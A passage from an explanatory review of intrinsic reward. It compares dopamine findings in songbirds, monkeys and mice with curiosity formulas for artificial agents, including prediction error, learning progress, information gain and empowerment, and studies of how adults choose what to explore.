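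Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. In each block of 150 attempts, Kasdin and colleagues identified which changes in sound went with more dopamine. Over the next 600 attempts that day, the song tended to shift in that direction. The link with earlier attempts was weaker, which suggests that dopamine was guiding the changes rather than accompanying them. Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that recordings alone cannot prove this. In adult finches, though, other researchers had already triggered dopamine release in Area X whenever a bird sang a particular syllable at a high pitch, and the birds came to sing that syllable higher.

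In a more recent preprint, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that dopamine peaks moved from later parts of the song to its start as the song matured. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of songs in adults, the songs gradually and severely deteriorated, so the birds evidently needed the signal to maintain the song as well as to learn it.

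For a finch, then, the closeness of his song to a remembered one seems to take the place of reward. Kasdin and colleagues compared each attempt with the bird's own adult song, but they also found more dopamine when an attempt contained a sound the bird was just picking up from his tutor's song. How the brain makes the comparison is still unknown. *Correctness is its own reward*, published in 2025, describes the problem as building an internal reward function from a memory.

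Like play, song practice is repetitive, clumsy at first, and done without external reward. But unlike a finch, which has a tutor's song as a fixed target, a kitten batting a ball has no remembered performance to match, as far as anyone knows. If play has a similar signal, it must depend on a different standard.

### Information that changes nothing

Butler's monkeys pushed a door for hours to look at a laboratory. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka asked whether the dopamine neurons that respond to water also respond to the prospect of finding something out. Two monkeys chose between coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey received a large or a tiny drink of water, with equal probability regardless of which colour it had chosen. Choosing one colour brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a shape unrelated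 to the size of the drink.

Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always. The information did not get them more water, but it might have let them prepare to swallow and so enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which a later shape always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived. Both monkeys still preferred to know at once. When the two colours swapped meanings, the monkeys switched their choice of colour.

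While the monkeys did the first task, the researchers recorded 47 neurons that they identified as probably dopaminergic and that responded to the value of water. On trials with only one target, the neurons typically became more active when it signaled that information was coming and less active when it signaled a meaningless shape. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was stronger on days when he chose information more often.

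Here the expectation of information acts as a reward. This is surprising under standard models of dopamine, because both colours were followed by the same amount of water on average. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka argue that information may be worth seeking because prediction errors depend on it. An animal that learns the outcome early from a cue can credit its actions then, instead of waiting for the water.

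The monkeys may have preferred the informative colour for other reasons. Good news might please a monkey more than bad news disappoints it, which would make the informative colour pleasant on average. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops the related idea that an animal enjoys anticipating a reward, and enjoys the anticipation more after a pleasant surprise. On that account, the monkeys wanted information only for the anticipation it brought. The experiment also concerned information about water that was certain to arrive, so it does not show that dopamine neurons signal the value of information unrelated to food or drink, such as what happens when a ball rolls under a chair.

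### Is novelty a bonus or a warning?

Some dopamine neurons respond to things simply because they are new. Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed in 2002 that this response encourages exploration. Novelty could increase either of two terms in the prediction error. One is r, the reward signal, which would get a bonus that shrinks as the thing becomes familiar. The other is V(s′), the value of the new situation, which would make the animal start out optimistic about anything unfamiliar. Suppose a kitten gives an unfamiliar box a starting value of 0.5 and everything else in the room a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, walking up to the box produces a prediction error of 0.45, even if the box is empty. Each uneventful visit then lowers the box's value until the kitten loses interest.

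Either an increase in the reward r or an optimistic starting value would send the kitten to the box and produce a burst of dopamine on the way. But only the increase in r would make novelty a primary intrinsic reward. With an optimistic starting value, the kitten would approach because it expected some other reward, perhaps food.

*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008) gives some support for optimism about new options. People made choices to earn rewards, and the model that best matched their choices gave new items higher starting values than familiar ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, tracked this bonus. However, the brain scans did not measure dopamine directly, and because the task offered rewards, people had reason to hope that a new option would bring one.

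Animals also fear new things, which a bonus cannot explain. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, put an unfamiliar object into a large arena and tracked the noses and tails of 26 mice. At first, all the mice approached nose first, keeping their tails well back, and then retreated. Some later relaxed and let their tails come near the object, while others never did. Mice that met a familiar object in an unexpected place also began cautiously but relaxed much sooner.

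Akiti and colleagues then destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, in 17 mice. These mice spent more time near a new object than 17 mice given sham surgery, and they exposed their tails to it more often. So dopamine in this region normally limits how much mice approach new objects. In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse assigns a new object an initial level of threat and corrects it using threat prediction errors. The calculation is much like the one behind Kakade and Dayan's optimism, except that the mouse starts by expecting harm.

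Both accounts could be right about different parts of the brain. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) found that new cues evoked strong dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum in mice, while signals in the ventral striatum did not respond to a cue until it had been paired with a reward. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) found that the signal in the tail grew with a stimulus's novelty and intensity but did not reflect its reward value.

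The division is less clear than that. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new, neutral stimuli raised dopamine in the accumbens core of mice, and that the response faded with repetition. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* (2025) reports a strong and lasting effect of novelty in the same region. A rise in dopamine there doesn't necessarily mean that the animal finds novelty rewarding. According to *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024), the brain could use the response to track how uncertain it is about an option, and explore accordingly.

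The threat account may help explain why animals often inspect an object warily before they play with it. But neither a bonus nor a warning explains why a kitten keeps pouncing on a ball it has already pounced on many times.

### Does dopamine carry a prediction error at all?

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argued that dopamine helps an animal work out what causes the events that matter to it, and that it does not signal prediction errors, even for food. If they are right, the comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker.

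A kitten that learns from prediction errors estimates at the kitchen door how much fish will follow, whereas in Jeong and colleagues' model, ANCCR, it looks back from the fish to what came before. If the kitten nearly always passed the door just before finding fish, and seldom passed it at other times, the door is a likely cause. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on autism and behaviour therapy, explains that in ANCCR the memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart, so the kitten looks further back when fish is rare.

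Defenders of the prediction-error account have replied with an experiment to distinguish it from its rival. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue predicted a reward, then weakened the link by giving extra rewards at other times. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened it more than those that followed a different cue. Qian and colleagues took this as evidence that animals learn by looking ahead. The animals could have come to expect unannounced rewards at any moment, so the original cue would have predicted less.

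*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes this conclusion. If two cues lead to the same reward, animals may come to treat them as the same cue. Every reward in the second condition would then still follow that cue, which would protect the original link even in an animal that learned by looking back. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on the animals having generalised between the cues.

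*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learned more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards were further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. Mice given ten pairings an hour would therefore learn about as much in a day as mice given one an hour. This finding is harder to explain with most prediction error models, in which more pairings produce more learning. ANCCR explains it, but a prediction error model that adjusted its learning rate to the gap might do so too.

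Dopamine could also signal prediction errors that are not specifically about reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Animals normally learn something about such a cue. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue, this learning disappeared. They concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and do not carry value.

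If Seitz and colleagues are right, dopamine could help a child at play learn that a lever rings a bell, even if the bell is not rewarding at all. Dopamine could then support learning from exploration without any intrinsic reward, but something else would have to explain why the child keeps pressing the lever. Jeong and colleagues' account still needs something in the place of reward, because an animal must treat some events as important enough to look for their causes. The finches remain the best evidence for a prediction error outside feeding, because their dopamine depended on how each attempt compared with recent ones.

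### During social play

None of these experiments recorded dopamine while animals played together, so they don't show whether social play produces a teaching signal of this kind. The closest evidence comes from courtship. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues compared male finches' dopamine responses during drinking, singing and courtship, and found that the error signals adjusted to a partner's feedback. A partner's behaviour can therefore affect such a signal, but a courting male, unlike an animal at play, is pursuing a serious goal.

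The drug experiments show that dopamine affects how hard rats will work for play, but because a drug acts throughout the session, they cannot show what a rat learns from one pounce. The recordings show that cells in the periaqueductal gray and prefrontal cortex respond during play, which is not enough to identify a prediction error.

Researchers could adapt the finch experiments to look for a prediction error in play. They could measure dopamine in young rats as they wrestle and score how the partner responds to each pounce. If dopamine carries a prediction error, it should rise when the partner responds more playfully than it has in recent bouts, and fall when the partner ignores the pounce. The rat should then repeat the moves that came with a rise. To show that dopamine was the cause, they would also have to trigger or block its release after particular moves, as Markowitz and colleagues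 triggered it in their mice, and see whether the rat's play changed.

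## What do the intrinsic rewards given to artificial agents measure?

We know what an artificial agent's intrinsic reward measures because a designer wrote the formula, whereas neuroscientists are still looking for what serves as reward when a mouse explores an empty arena. Most of these formulas measure how rarely the agent has met a situation, how badly it predicted what it saw, how fast its predictions are improving, how much it has learned, or how much it can control.

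Designers of curious agents usually use "prediction error" to mean a mistake about what the agent will observe, such as the next picture from its camera, whereas dopamine researchers use it to mean a mistake about how much reward is coming. One agent can make both kinds of mistake, because it can use its mistake about the picture as its reward, r, and then learn from that reward in the ordinary way.

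### A wall, a screen and a puzzle

Suppose an agent in a bare room can turn to a blank wall, a screen of random noise or a puzzle box. The box has four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. The agent starts with a list of 16 possible ways the buttons could be wired to the lamps, and each visit to the box rules out half of those that remain.

Before each look, the agent predicts what it will see. It is always right about the wall, so its error there is 0. Its error on the screen averages 1.0 however long it watches. On the puzzle, its error is 1.0 on the first visit, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows how much reward five intrinsic reward measures give over four visits to each, and where an agent ends up after trying all three. The rows use different units, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

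| Reward | Wall | Screen | Puzzle | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 | 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 | 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 | each in turn |
| Prediction error | 0 | 1.0 a visit | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | the screen |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 on average | 0.2 a visit after the first | the puzzle, until its error stops falling |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 1 bit a visit | the puzzle, until it knows the wiring |
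| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 2 bits a visit | the puzzle, for good |

### Counting visits

The simplest formula pays for rarity:

bonus = 1/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has been in the situation, including the current visit. The first visit earns a reward of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A visit count measures familiarity, which is only loosely related to knowledge. An agent that always picks the thing it has visited least will spend a third of its time looking at the wall, even though it learned everything it could from the wall at first glance.

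The designer also has to decide what counts as the same situation. The figures in the table are for an agent that counts visits to places. If it counts exact pictures instead, n stays at 1 because the noise on the screen never repeats, and the agent earns the full bonus for every frame. Ordinary camera images cause a similar problem, because two views of the same hall rarely match in every pixel.

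In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues proposed a remedy called the pseudo-count, which infers how familiar a picture is from how much seeing it once more changes the probability a model assigns to it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with four possible labels. The model first assigns each label a probability of 1/4. After seeing one label once, it assigns that label 2/5, an increase that corresponds to a count of one. The probability of a label seen hundreds of times would hardly change with another sighting, so its count is high and its bonus small.

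### Prediction error

An agent with this reward earns more the worse its prediction was:

reward = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

The function f is the agent's prediction from its state s and action a, φ(s′) is a summary of what it observes next, and the double bars denote the distance between the two. Over four visits, the agent receives a total reward of 2.8 from the puzzle and 4.0 from the screen. The gap keeps widening because the agent is learning to predict the puzzle but cannot learn to predict the noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

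More training does not solve this problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that even with a perfect model, the agent would still earn reward for whatever is truly random. Events that are predictable in principle can have the same effect if the agent's model is too simple to learn them or if the agent cannot see their causes.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published two versions of artificial curiosity in 1991. They are easy to confuse, but they lead an agent to different places in the room. Burda and colleagues class his *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers* as a method that rewards prediction error, and his *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* as one that rewards improvement in prediction.

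Burda and colleagues ran the first large test of prediction error as an agent's only reward. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The agents never received the score during training. They also received no signal that a game had ended, because in a game like Breakout an agent can score well just by learning to stay alive. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because losing a life took them back to the start. They had seen the start so often that they could predict it well, so they received little reward there.

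The agents' performance depended heavily on the summary φ. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated their errors. Another version of φ kept the features that helped a network learn to infer the agent's action from two successive pictures. Agents with this φ outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents whose φ was a fixed network with random settings did so in 70 per cent.

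Curious agents could play impressively. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks became harder to predict as more disappeared, so a curious agent kept hitting bricks and collected points as a result. A Mario agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game found 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator.

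Random play is a low standard, however, and in some games the curious agents did worse than that. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents' successes are partly due to game designers, who arrange for players to see new things as they make progress. Outside games, progress may not lead to new things as reliably.

Smaller tests also show that results depend on the task. In *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, Li (2026) hid the task reward in two standard problems. An agent rewarded for prediction error scored about 81 at balancing a pole, compared with 9 for an agent that received no reward. On a taxi-driving task, it scored about −1,263, well below the unrewarded agent's −772. Li promotes a rival method in this preprint, so the figures need independent confirmation, but the taxi result is not surprising, because an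 agent can drive unpredictably without delivering passengers.

### Adding a bonus to a task reward

Most designers want an agent to do a particular job, and they use an intrinsic reward to help it find the extrinsic one. The usual method is a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β (beta) sets how much the bonus counts. Burda and colleagues used a β of 0.01, without tuning it, on five Atari games in which points are rare. The bonus improved the score in four of them.

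Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. Agents with only this reward never reached that room in any trial, so they had no success to learn from. Agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

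A small β does not remove the attraction of noise. Suppose that the screen pays 1.0 at every step, β is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of watching for ever is

0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99² + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1

A task reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so an agent that knows where the goal is still does better by watching the screen. Reducing β to 0.001 cuts the value of watching to 0.1, and the agent goes to the goal instead. But if each step also carries a small penalty, a bonus that small may not outweigh the penalties for walking into an unexplored room. The right β depends on distances and rewards that the designer may not know in advance.

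A bonus that fades is safer, because the task reward eventually outweighs it. Designers can accidentally undo this by rescaling novelty according to how much it varies in the latest batch of experience, which Belikov (2026) warns against in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. When everything has become familiar, the remaining differences in novelty are tiny, but rescaling makes them large again, so the agent keeps pursuing novelty that has almost disappeared.

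Belikov also describes an "easy" workaround for noise, in which the agent predicts only features that reveal its own actions. This should remove anything the agent cannot affect, such as the screen in the bare room. But Burda and colleagues had already tried such features in the maze with the television, and the agents still slowed down. This may be because the agent itself changed the channel, so a change on the screen was good evidence of what it had just done.

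### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's other idea was to reward improvement:

reward = earlier error − latest error

The puzzle now gives a reward of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 on the second visit, and 0.2 again on the third and fourth. The wall gives no reward because the agent's error there is always 0, and the screen gives none on average because the error there never falls. The agent goes to the puzzle and leaves once its error stops falling. It must sometimes try things at random to find the puzzle, because on a first visit it has no earlier error to compare.

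The reward depends heavily on how the designer calculates improvement. Errors on the screen will vary from one visit to the next, perhaps 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8. If improvement is the drop in error since the last visit, the values are +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, so gains and losses nearly cancel. Averaging the errors over two visits gives a steady 1.0 and no progress. But if the designer rewards any change in error, up or down, the agent gets a reward of 0.4 a visit from the screen, twice as much as from the puzzle.

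Belikov gives a version that tests the model on the same observation before and after learning from it. This version can also reward noise. Suppose the agent moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each picture it sees. Its error on that picture falls from 1.0 to 0.9, giving a reward of 0.1. The next random picture gives about the same reward, so the agent keeps being rewarded for improving on pictures it will never see again.

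Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, found a way to avoid this problem. They compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a simple setting where an agent chose which of several numbers to observe and predict. In one test, one number was constant, one drifted slowly and two were noisy. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in a predictor's weights, worked well if each predictor could adjust its own learning rate. When a predictor's guesses kept switching between too high and too low, it was probably fitting noise, so it lowered its learning rate. Its weights then changed less, and the agent received less reward for observing the noisy number.

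Rewards that require improvement could lead to worse behaviour when there is always more to learn. A predictor that tracks a drifting number is always learning, but its error may stay level, in which case the reward for learning progress is zero. The agent may then ignore the number until the prediction error has grown.

The best-known demonstration of learning progress is the Playground Experiment, which Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner published in 2007. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes how they put a four-legged robot, the learner, on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit with its leg, and a second robot. If the learner looked at the second robot while making sounds, the second robot imitated them at a different pitch. The learner could turn its head, open and close its mouth, swing a leg and make sounds,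 but it started with no knowledge of what these actions did.

The robot learned to predict the results of its actions and tracked how fast its errors were falling for different kinds of action in different situations. It gradually learned which actions and situations to group together. It usually chose the actions for which its errors were falling fastest, and occasionally tried others.

In a typical run, the robot first moved at random and then tried its movements one at a time. Next it directed them at things around it, often unsuitably, such as by vocalising at the elephant or trying to hit the other robot when it was out of reach. Later it bit the elephant, hit the hanging toy and finally "talked" to the other robot. The researchers had not programmed this order, and in some runs the order changed or the behaviour was quite different. Oudeyer argues that observers could easily mistake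 such stages for a built-in plan unfolding.

The experiment shows that a single reward can produce an orderly sequence of activities that looks like an infant's play. The designers also contributed a good deal by choosing the robot's movements and senses, the toys, and a companion that answered. The robot turned to its companion late because the answers were harder to predict than the feel of a toy elephant in its mouth, so the order of the stages depended partly on what was on the mat.

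Learning progress also resembles the dopamine signal in young zebra finches, since both compare the latest error with recent ones. But the finch's signal looks like a reward prediction error, whereas the robot's reward is the improvement itself. A robot finch built like the robot on the play mat would get no more reward from singing once it could no longer improve. Real adult finches keep singing, though they have other reasons to do so.

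### Information gain and disagreement

Learning progress judges learning by its effect on errors. Information gain measures the change in what the agent believes:

information gain = sum over all possible worlds w of p(w) × log₂[p(w)/q(w)]

Here q(w) is the probability the agent gave to a world before the observation, and p(w) is the probability it gives afterwards. At first, each of the 16 possible wirings has a probability of 1/16. After one visit, eight wirings remain, each with a probability of 1/8, and the gain is 8 × 1/8 × log₂2 = 1 bit. Four visits bring a total of 4 bits and leave one wiring, so a fifth visit adds no information.

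The agent gets no reward from the screen because the pictures carry no information about the wiring or any other lasting fact. Belikov explains this by dividing the agent's uncertainty about its next observation into a part that would disappear if the agent knew the true state of the world and a part that would remain. Information gain rewards the agent only for reducing the first part.

The reward therefore depends on which facts the designer includes in the state of the world. In Belikov's example, an agent throws a fair die. If it is rewarded for learning which face is up, every throw gives it log₂6, or about 2.6 bits, and it can keep collecting this reward forever by throwing again. The agent would keep watching the screen for the same reason if the designer included the current picture in the state of the world. If the agent is rewarded only for learning whether the die is fair, the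 reward shrinks toward zero as it keeps throwing.

A robot in a kitchen also faces problems far more complex than a list of 16 wirings. Oudeyer objects that exact calculations of this kind need a complete list of possibilities from the start and soon require too much computation. In his example, a baby wants a box of sweets that is out of reach. The baby can't work out the odds that pushing a chair to the box and climbing up will work, because it has never thought of that plan.

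Model disagreement is a cheaper substitute. The designer trains several models, each from a different starting point, and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ:

disagreement = average over the models of (model's prediction − average prediction)²

Suppose two models predict that a lamp's brightness will be 2 and 6. The average is 4, each model is 2 away from it, and the disagreement is 4. If both models later predict 5, the disagreement is 0. On the noisy screen, both should eventually learn to predict the same average grey. They will then agree, and the reward will be zero, even though both are wrong about every frame. The method can fail early on, because models that have not yet seen much noise may disagree about it and so reward the agent for watching it. It can also fail because the models learn from the same experience and may all make the same mistake, which leaves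 the agent with no reward for returning to what they predict wrongly.

### Empowerment

An agent can also receive reward for being in a position to affect things, whether or not it learns anything. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that the next observation, S′, reveals about the action, A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might divide its choices among its actions. If it presses the four buttons equally often, the lamp shows which one it pressed, which is log₂4 = 2 bits of information. The wall looks the same whatever the agent does. The screen changes constantly, but its changes don't depend on the agent's actions, so the wall and the screen both give a reward of 0.

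In practice, an agent can estimate this with a second model, which guesses the action from the situations before and after it. The reward for each action is then

log₂(probability the model gives to the action) − log₂(probability with which the agent chose it)

If the lamp lets the model identify the button with certainty, a button that the agent presses a quarter of the time earns log₂1 − log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. With the screen, the model can only assign the button a probability of 1/4, so the two terms cancel and the reward is zero. When movements vary in size, an agent can increase this reward without limit by making larger and larger movements, so Belikov recommends capping their range.

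Empowerment is measured only over the number of steps the designer specifies. Belikov imagines an agent that sets two switches at random, one after the other, and then sees a light that comes on only if the settings differ. Knowing only the second setting gives no information about whether the light will be on, so an agent that has forgotten its first choice and measures its influence one step at a time gets an empowerment of 0. Measured over both steps, empowerment is 1 bit, because the two settings together determine whether the light is on.

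The greater difficulty is that empowerment does not fall as the agent learns. The four buttons still give a reward of 2 bits on the thousandth visit, as on the first, so the agent never leaves the box. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to how some people get hooked on computer games.

This failure makes empowerment somewhat appealing as a model of play. Unlike a reward for surprise, empowerment still rewards the child on her hundredth swing, because the swing responds to what she does. But children also leave the swing of their own accord, and empowerment alone does not explain why.

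### Are these rewards really for exploring?

An agent may get stuck watching a noisy screen because its learning algorithm is poor, or because watching the screen is the best way to earn its reward. To separate these possibilities, Viteri and colleagues set learning aside in their October 2026 paper and asked what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly. They designed one small environment to find out.

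The environment is a machine with a display and an alarm. The alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The display shows a digit in a random colour, and the agent can choose the digit by pressing a button. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so there is nothing to learn from it. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display turns off. In play mode, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. It can listen for the alarm in either mode.

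Viteri and colleagues count one way of acting as better exploration than another if the experience it produces could substitute for the other's, but not the reverse. By this standard, inspection is better than play. An agent that has inspected the machine can simulate the display by choosing digits and tossing a coin for the colours. An agent that chose play cannot work out the answer that inspection gives, because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent.

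Several well-known rewards nevertheless favour play. A pseudo-count bonus does so when the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more, because the active display shows a wider variety of symbols. A reward for surprise does so because the colours are unpredictable. Empowerment gives 1 bit for each step with the display active, because the agent can control the digit, and nothing once the display is off. The agent therefore keeps a toy it already understands and gives up the one thing it could have learned.

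Information gain does better. Viteri and colleagues gave equal probability to the alarm ringing and not ringing, and made each further step of delay half as likely as the one before. Inspection is then worth 1 bit immediately and another bit, on average, from listening for the alarm. Play is worth the same 2 bits in total, but they arrive more slowly. The agent therefore inspects unless it has infinitely many steps and does not discount future rewards, in which case the two modes tie.

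Whether this tie counts as a failure is debatable. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent in play mode would put the chance of a later ring at about one in a thousand. On average, it knows almost as much as the inspecting agent. It would still be wrong if the alarm were due at step 500, and Viteri and colleagues require good exploration to work in every possible world, however unlikely. But a designer who cares about average results could reasonably accept the tie.

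Their second example concerns rewards for the amount by which beliefs change. An agent can learn four unknown bits (yes-or-no facts) all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. A reward for information gain correctly favors the first option, with 4 bits against 3. A different reward is the total change in the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations of bits, counting increases and decreases alike. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning one bit always brings a total change of 1, so learning three separately brings 3. The agent therefore gets more reward for learning less, because the learning is spread over more steps.

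This is the same mistake as rewarding any change in error, up or down, on the noisy screen. In learning progress, rises and falls cancel, so the total reward depends only on where the agent started and finished. If every change counts as positive, the agent earns more reward by taking a longer route between the same two points.

For a finite list of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always ranks the better explorer higher if the agent starts by giving every world some probability. They also define a score that does this for any set of worlds, but no general method can calculate it. In small planning tests on 22 sets of worlds, a simplified version of this score beat a standard belief-based reward in 18, tied in two and lost in two, though an earlier benchmark had produced no wins. They do not claim their score is better in general.

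The alarm machine is artificial in an important way, because the agent's first choice is permanent. An agent that could switch modes might leave the display once its reward fell, or press a button by accident, and discover the answer anyway. Still, the results show that better learning algorithms alone will not make these rewards produce good exploration, because if the display gives the highest reward, a more efficient learner will just choose it sooner.

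### Can the rewards correct one another?

Belikov bases his September 2026 research agenda on the observation that the rewards have different weaknesses and so might work better together. One of his examples is skill discovery, in which an agent receives a random label at the start of each run and earns reward if a second model can predict the label from the agent's position. If the agent starts at the centre of a circle, it can earn this reward by assigning each label a slice of the circle and taking a single step into the right slice. This gives it many distinguishable "skills", even though it has hardly moved. Adding a reward for being far from places it has already visited would push it outwards.

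Another example is an agent that can change the pixels of a picture. Empowerment encourages it to make many different pictures, which will probably look like noise. Belikov would add a reward that is high when one part of a picture helps predict another. The agent could then get a high reward by drawing the same checkerboard every time, so he would add a third reward for variety between pictures, and a small penalty for each action to discourage pointless pixel changes. He admits that the agent might still cycle forever through a limited set of patterns. The designer also has four weights to set, which gives more ways to get the balance wrong.

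Belikov doubts that any change to an information-based reward will stop an agent from staying with a toy indefinitely, and suggests changing the environment instead. In his first proposed experiment, predators hunt prey and every action uses energy. A predator that runs low on energy moves weakly and erratically, so it has less influence over what happens next, and its empowerment falls. The agent gets no reward for food itself, but it has to leave the toy and eat to keep its empowerment high. It would play when well fed and hunt when hungry, which is roughly what Burghardt's fifth criterion implies for animals.

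Other agents might also interrupt the camping by competing for the toy or making its behaviour less predictable, but they could instead keep a toy each or become toys for one another. Suppose two agents exchange messages from an alphabet of eight, and each reliably answers a given message with the same reply. Each can earn log₂8 = 3 bits per exchange, even if the messages mean nothing and neither agent does anything else.

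Belikov's second experiment would give each module in a network its own intrinsic reward, to see whether the modules specialise and cooperate without a shared goal. In the third, he would build an agent with two levels. The lower level would first practise moving without a goal, rewarded for a mixture of learning progress, prediction error and variety. The upper level would later set targets for it. He has so far published only the designs. For the energy experiment, he plans to record how long the agents spend on toys and how low their energy falls before they go after prey, then repeat the test with the effects of hunger on movement switched off.

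## Which of these measures predict how people and animals explore?

If a room contains a wall, a noisy screen and a puzzle, which one an agent ends up at depends on its reward, and the same should be true of a person. Someone who enjoys being surprised should keep playing a game of pure chance, but someone who enjoys getting better at things should give it up. Researchers can therefore let people choose between activities, write a formula for each candidate reward, and check which formula best predicts the choices.

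### Adults and the unlearnable monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, did this online with 382 adults. On each turn, a player picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one member, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the food. The next family also had a second, irrelevant feature. In the third, which was harder, the food depended on two features together. The last family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, players had 250 free choices. They earned a dollar regardless of how well they did.

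About half the players were told to learn as much as they could about all the families and to expect a test afterwards. They chose the random family 37 per cent of the time, more than any other. The remaining players, who only had to finish, preferred the easiest family and chose the random one 23 per cent of the time.

The players who expected a test may have had a good reason to persist, even though they looked rather like the agent at the noisy screen. Anyone preparing for a test would spend time on the subject they kept getting wrong, as long as they thought they could learn it.

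Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices with a simple sum:

appeal of a family = a × success rate + b × learning progress

The success rate covers the player's last 15 guesses on that family, and learning progress is the improvement from the earlier to the later part of those guesses. Suppose a player has gone from 40 to 80 per cent correct on one family and stayed at 60 per cent on another. The success rate is 60 per cent for both, so only learning progress can explain a preference between them. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each player, and either could be negative.

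The weighted sum of success rate and learning progress predicted choices better than either measure alone for more than 70 per cent of players in each group, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Its advantage was clear for about 60 per cent. Learning progress therefore helps to predict what people choose, whether or not anyone has told them to learn.

This doesn't mean that people generally seek learning progress. The average b was close to zero (0.08 in the group without a test and 0.06 in the other), with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Some players must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave families at which they were improving.

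Of the players who followed learning progress (b positive, a near zero), 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. The players who followed progress also spent less time on the random family. Some of the difference may be due to ability, because a quick learner has more progress to follow.

Ten and colleagues mostly left novelty out of the model, although success rate and learning progress still mattered when they included it. Their reason applies to many studies of this kind. A family becomes familiar when a player picks it repeatedly, so a model that uses familiarity to predict the next pick is only predicting choices from earlier choices. Its predictions will often be right, but they won't explain why the player liked the family.

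Novelty did better in a different task. Modirshanechi and colleagues reported in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) that people searching for a reward kept returning to a stochastic part of the environment, and that novelty-seeking best explained this.

### Four-year-olds playing hide-and-seek

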